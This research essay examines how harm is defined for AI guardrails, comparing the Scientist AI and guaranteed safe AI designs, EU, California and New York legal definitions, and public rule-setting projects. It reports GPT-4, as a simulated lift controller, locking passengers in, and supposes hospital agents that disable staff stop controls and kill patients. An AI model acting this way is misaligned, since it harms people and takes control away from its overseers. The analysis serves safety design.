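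Disagreement between raters matters most when it follows their backgrounds. Suppose 100 people rate an insult aimed at a small religious group. All ten raters who belong to the group call it harmful, and so do ten of the other 90. A majority vote labels the insult harmless by 80 to 20, although every rater from the targeted group disagrees. Four annotators or three models are too few to reveal such a pattern. Recording the backgrounds of a larger group of raters would reveal it, but somebody would still have to decide how much weight to give the targeted group's judgement.

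Adding more models may not help either. In a post about a paper at a 2026 machine-learning conference, the Stanford AI Lab wrote that language models predict what other models will say better than they predict the truth. When they are wrong, they are "wrong together", so polling them cannot recover the right answer. The finding concerns facts rather than definitions, and a short announcement is weak evidence. But shared errors seem at least as likely with a word like "harm", where no calculation can show which reading is right. Berlin and Swanda used models from three companies to reduce this risk, but acknowledge that models of the same generation may still share biases.

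More agreement between models can reduce semantic coverage. Suppose a guardrail blocks any action that at least one of five models classifies as harmful. If only one model applies the intended reading of a rule and classifies an action as harmful, the guardrail blocks it. If the designer then rewrites the rule so that all five models agree with the majority, the guardrail allows the action. Both of He and colleagues' remedies reduce the variety of readings on which a cautious guardrail relies. This helps when the discarded readings are mistakes, but the entropy score cannot show whether they are.

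Label counts are also an incomplete measure of coverage, because coverage depends on probabilities. A model that answers "not harassment" might be 55 per cent sure or 99 per cent sure, and it has come close to excluding the other reading only if it is 99 per cent sure. A more direct test would use cases where the intended reading and a tempting alternative lead to different answers, and ask the model how probable it is that each case counts as harm. The 26 conversations that Cisco's first definition missed would be good first cases.

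### From conversations to actions

In content moderation, most of what a rater needs is in the text. Neither of Cisco's two labels depends on whether anyone was hurt, so a request for a defamatory letter about a colleague gets the same label whether the user sends the letter or throws it away. This suits a company that wants to control what its chatbot writes, but a guardrail for an agent has to predict an action's consequences.

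High agreement on conversations does not imply high agreement on actions, because raters have to predict an action's effects before they can apply the definition. For example, a command that deletes a hospital's scans contains no threats or insults, and whether it harms anyone depends on whether copies exist and who will need them. Two raters can agree on what "injury" means and still disagree about the deletion because only one of them expects the backup to work. The rate of disagreement would not show whether raters differed over the forecast or the definition.

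He and colleagues give one example that involves an action. They asked GPT-4 to play the controller of a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. An earlier passenger had said that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple then insisted on going to the lobby, GPT-4 shut them in the lift for their own safety. After the researchers told it that some time had passed, it let them out on the grounds that keeping them there risked doing more harm than good.

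The decision depended on whether confinement counts as harm and on a forecast based on a stranger's report. A clearer definition would have helped only with the first. The lift was imaginary, and a single conversation cannot show how often an agent would act this way.

WildChat reflects what ordinary users ask, so a disagreement rate of 1 in 1,000 describes ordinary requests. An agent that compares many plans may reach unusual cases far more often, for the same reason that a search for the cheapest storage plan keeps finding plans that delete needed scans. The rate also counts every error equally, whether a model misjudges a rude joke or a plan that could kill somebody.

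An experiment on actions would need a simulated setting, such as a hospital network, that records what happens after each action. People could judge the outcomes without seeing the written definition, and a model given only the definition would label the harmful actions in advance. For each harm the model missed, researchers could then check whether it had failed to predict the outcome or had predicted it correctly but not counted it as harm.

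## Who decides what counts as harm

An experiment like that could show where a written definition and people's judgement disagree, but somebody would still have to decide which to correct. The designers of guardrails and verifiers give that decision to different people. Legislators in the EU, California and New York have written legal definitions of serious AI harm, and two AI companies have asked members of the public which rules their models should follow.

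### What the designs propose

Guaranteed safe AI gives the public the largest role, since Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have people set risk limits by collective deliberation. They argue that outsiders can oversee a written specification more easily than an opaque or secret training procedure. In other dangerous industries, a developer has to state every assumption behind its claim to meet a risk limit, and the regulator or the public can reject any of them.

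They also expect that once a good specification exists, developers could check each new system against it at little extra cost. That would reduce the temptation to cut corners. But if the specification leaves out a harm, every system that reuses it will have the same gap.

For the 2025 guardrail from Bengio and colleagues, whoever builds the process that records harm will in effect decide what counts as harm, but no one has built that process yet.

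In the 2026 Scientist AI design, the designers define the harmful event H and set both risk limits, one for each answer and one for the whole deployment. Bengio and colleagues say that H affects only the deployed guardrail and their analysis of the system, which suggests that designers could rewrite it without retraining the predictor. However, they also require training to give enough weight to questions about whether an answer would cause H, so the predictor may have had little training on a kind of harm that designers add later. A small change of wording should take little work, but a new harm might need a new training run.

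| Design | Who writes the definition | Who checks it | Who can revise it | Who is answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed safe AI | Ideally the public sets the limits, and experts or AI tools write the formula | Regulators and outside observers | Whoever set the limits, after a challenge | The developer, who has to demonstrate safety |
| 2025 guardrail | Whoever builds the process that records harm | Not settled | Whoever runs that process | Not settled |
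| 2026 Scientist AI | The designers | Auditors check the rules for releasing answers, but not whether H is the right event | The designers | Not settled |

*AI Safety* (2026) proposes putting Scientist AI inside a larger system, where partly independent controls supplement the predictor's estimates. These controls could catch a bad forecast, but they would catch a bad definition of harm only if some of them used a different definition.

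### Three laws and two definitions

The EU's AI Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four results. SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* lists them:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
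- serious harm to property or the environment

Under Article 73 of the Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must report such incidents to national authorities. High-risk is a legal category that depends mostly on what the system is for.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, uses a much higher bar. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the law, defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury for more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to property. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

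- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

New York's RAISE Act originally set its threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage (Burgher Gray, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). An amending bill printed in January (New York State Senate, 2026) replaced this with California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

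California also lowered its threshold. An early analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a version of SB 53 that required more than 100 victims, while the committee's later analysis describes one that required more than 50. The change brought accidents with 51 to 100 victims under the law.

### The hospital agent under each law

Suppose an agent manages a hospital's computers. It runs on a frontier model, meaning one large enough for both state laws to cover, and the EU would classify the agent as high-risk. The table gives four versions of what might go wrong.

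| What happens | Serious incident in the EU? | Catastrophic harm in California and New York? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes records by mistake, but nobody is hurt | Perhaps, under the clauses on rights or property | No |
| The same mistake kills one patient and seriously injures 12 | Yes | No, because only 13 people are affected |
| Copies of the agent make the mistake at 20 hospitals in one night, and three patients die at each | Yes | Probably not, because a mistake is not one of the three listed behaviours |
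| The copies first disable the controls that staff use to stop them, and the same 60 patients die | Yes | Yes, if the deaths count as a single incident |

In the third version, the 60 deaths are well above the threshold in the state laws, but an accidental deletion is probably not a cyberattack, murder and assault generally require a guilty state of mind, and the model has not evaded anyone's control. A guardrail that copied the legal definition exactly could therefore approve an action that it predicted would kill 60 people.

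Both states also define a *critical safety incident*, which can cover much smaller harms. It includes losing control of a frontier model if this causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. It is debatable whether the hospital's developer lost control of an agent that had permission to delete files. If it did, California requires the developer to report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York requires a report within 72 hours of when the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

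In Europe, the duties of the company that made the underlying model are less clear. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to keep track of serious incidents. *AI Act incident notification* argues that this contradicts the Act's definition of "serious incident".

### Which clauses could work in a guardrail

A guardrail needs an event whose probability it can estimate before the action. The laws mostly require reports and published plans, so officials and companies can argue afterwards about what a vague word means. The table shows how much of each clause a designer could turn into a yes-or-no event.

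| Clause | What a guardrail could predict | What needs a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a person (EU) | Whether anyone dies within a set period | Whether the system "indirectly" led to the death |
| More than 50 people dead or seriously injured (California, New York) | The number of victims | Which injuries are serious, and what a single incident is |
| More than $1 billion in damage to property (California, New York) | The cost of repair or replacement | The value of intangible property, such as lost data |
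| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure (EU) | How long a service stops | When a disruption is irreversible |
| Conduct that would be a crime if a human did it (California, New York) | Whether money or goods change hands without consent | What intent means for a model |
| Infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights (EU) | Very little | Which rights apply, and whether the infringement was lawful or justified |

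The law firm DLA Piper (2025) writes that the AI Act leaves many terms in its definition of a serious incident vague or undefined, and that industry has widely criticised this. In September 2025 the Commission published draft guidance to clarify these terms and invited comments (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

Even a clause with a clear number can be hard to apply to one action at a time. In the example with 20 hospitals, each guardrail evaluates a deletion that might kill three people, so together the deletions might kill 60. If H is "more than 50 people die", every guardrail can correctly estimate that its own agent's deletion has almost no chance of causing H, and all 20 approve. To catch this, somebody would have to monitor the copies together or set a much lower number for each hospital.

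The numbers in the state laws also describe only the size of the harm. A catastrophic risk has to be "foreseeable and material", but the definition gives no minimum probability for a harm to count as material. A designer who took H from the statute would still have to choose the threshold.

One exclusion in both state laws addresses a problem with LawZero's no-answer baseline. In the earlier example, two chatbots each released a poison recipe because the user could get it from the other. Under the laws, a developer is not responsible for a risk from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form, but only if it is available from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer is therefore not exempt just because another chatbot would provide the same information. A guardrail could adopt the same rule by comparing an answer with what the user could find without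 any AI.

Neither state counts risks from lawful federal government activity as catastrophic risks. That may be a sensible limit on what a state law regulates, but it would be dangerous to copy into a definition of harm, because it applies whether or not the activity hurts people.

Short summaries of a law can change its meaning. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, lists mass casualties, help with weapons, criminal conduct and escape from control as if any one of them were enough. The statute requires casualties or damage together with one of the last three. *What is California's AI safety law?*, from Brookings, mentions more than fifty deaths or $1 billion in damage but omits serious injuries and the list of behaviours. These simplifications are reasonable for a reader, but a language model that learned the definition from them would use a different H.

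### Asking the public

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The sample was meant to represent the country in characteristics such as age, income and region. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, fewer than 40 each. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, kept those with broad support across different groups of voters, and rewrote them as principles for training.

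About half of the concepts and values in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, and more often described desired behaviour than behaviour to avoid. Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. So a large difference between the documents produced only a modest difference in measured behaviour. Anthropic later added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3, released in 2024.

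For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank several answers to prompts on which people's values differ, and to explain their choices. It compared the rankings with its existing Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. People mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI drafted possible changes and adopted some of them. These changes can influence later models, but OpenAI did not train a separate model on the public's choices.

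People who write rules from scratch have many more ways to differ from a company than people who rank answers written by the company's models, so the two projects don't show that the public moved closer to the companies between 2023 and 2025. In both projects, the company also chose the questions and made the final decision.

Both projects asked participants about a chatbot's behaviour in general, but neither asked them to define an event that a guardrail should prevent or to say how much risk of it they would accept. A requirement for broad support can also hide harm to a small group, as a majority vote on labels can.

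### Four views on authorship

Some people want experts to define harm, as engineers and doctors write standards for planes and drugs. Experts know how harm happens. For example, a hospital pharmacist can explain why a missing allergy record is more dangerous than a missing invoice, a difference that randomly chosen citizens might miss. But the pharmacist has no special authority to decide how many lost records a hospital should accept in exchange for cheaper storage, since other people bear the consequences.

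Others want society to define harm. *AI and World Models* (2026) holds that society must define the measures of AI safety in a form that people can test, so that results from a limited number of cases apply to whole classes of use. It counts a system as safe if the probability of harm multiplied by its severity stays below a certified level. Including severity would let a guardrail treat a bruise and a death differently, which it could not do if harm were a single yes-or-no event. But someone would have to put numbers on severity, and people may find it harder to agree on how many injuries equal one death than on whether both are harms.

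A definition learned from human judgements would avoid much of this writing. Dalrymple and colleagues consider methods that infer what people value from their choices, and identify three difficulties:

- Most kinds of data fit several accounts of what people value, even if the amount of data is unlimited.
- Many methods give very different results if their assumptions about how people choose are slightly wrong.
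- People usually cannot read the result, so they cannot easily find its mistakes.

If nurses at the hospital never delete old scans, they may regard deletion as harmful, or they may simply lack permission. Asking them would help, and Dalrymple and colleagues describe *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a method that gives the AI a reason to ask. A person and an AI share a goal that only the person knows, so the AI does best by learning from the person's feedback. This gives the nurses a say in how harm is defined, but patients have a say only if somebody asks them too.

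The last option is to guarantee protection only against harms that nearly everyone recognises, such as mass death. This makes agreement much easier, and a designer does not have to settle whether a lost record is a harm before preventing a massacre. California and New York have done something similar in defining catastrophic risk, and LawZero's theorem also works best for large harms. But the 13 patients in the second version of the hospital accident would get no guarantee and would have to rely on ordinary care, law and testing.

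These options can be combined. The public could decide which outcomes matter and how much risk is acceptable, experts could work out what leads to those outcomes, and a system could learn from human judgements where the wording is unclear. Nuclear and aviation regulators already divide the first two tasks roughly this way.

### Who sets the threshold

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published safety goals in a 1986 policy statement, after several years of public comment and trial use. The statement starts with the principle that living near a nuclear plant should not add significantly to a person's risk, and then sets a numerical limit. For people near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 per cent of their risk of death from all other accidents. If other accidents kill 5 in 10,000 people a year, the limit is 5 in 10 million. Because engineers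 cannot easily calculate deaths directly, the Commission also uses a proxy: damage to the reactor core should happen less often than about once in 10,000 years of operation.

Aviation regulators derived their best-known limit from accident records. Serious accidents used to occur about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from failures in the aircraft's systems, so system failures caused about one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 failures that could each cause a catastrophe, so they limited the probability of each to about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators allow less severe failures to be more frequent. The manufacturer has to show that its design meets these limits, and the regulator decides whether the evidence is good enough.

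Both methods start from a total risk that people can compare with something familiar, then divide it among parts of the system. Dalrymple and colleagues want the same for AI and describe a *societal risk curve*, which sets how often society will accept events of each size. For instance, it might allow one single-death accident a year but only one 1,000-death accident every 100,000 years.

Dividing the total acceptable risk among a model's actions leaves a guardrail with a tiny limit for each one. Suppose a regulator accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a model causes a catastrophe, and the model takes 100 million actions a year. The average action can then have a risk of at most 1 in 100 billion. Aviation engineers can support such small figures by testing components and combining the results, but nobody has a comparable list of components for everything a general-purpose agent might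 do. Burgher Gray raised a related objection to the original RAISE Act, asking how a developer could meaningfully test in a sandbox for harms that appear only at scale in the real world.

A stricter limit can also weaken the formal assurance. In the 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues point out that lowering the limit on a whole deployment usually makes more predictors count as dangerous, which can raise the theorem's bound on the chance that training produces one. They leave the choice of limit to the designer.

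The state laws leave their thresholds to developers too. Each large developer must publish a framework explaining how it defines and assesses the thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a large developer is one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Brookings estimates that California's law covers five to eight companies. An earlier version of California's bill would have required outside audits from 2030, but under the enacted law, developers only have to describe how they use third parties to assess risks.

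In New York, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. Only the attorney general can bring such a case, so an injured patient would have to sue under some other law. These penalties encourage developers to keep their promises, but also to promise little, because a company that always meets a lenient threshold is less likely to be fined than one that sometimes misses a strict one. The first fine is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue.

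Revising the definition of harm is harder than revising a threshold. California requires an annual review of three definitions in SB 53, but these concern which models and companies the law covers, not what counts as a catastrophic risk. New York's new AI office can recommend any change to the law in its annual reports, starting in 2028, but the legislature has to enact it. In the EU, the Commission can issue guidance explaining the existing wording, but a new definition would require legislation. By contrast, a developer can change its own framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
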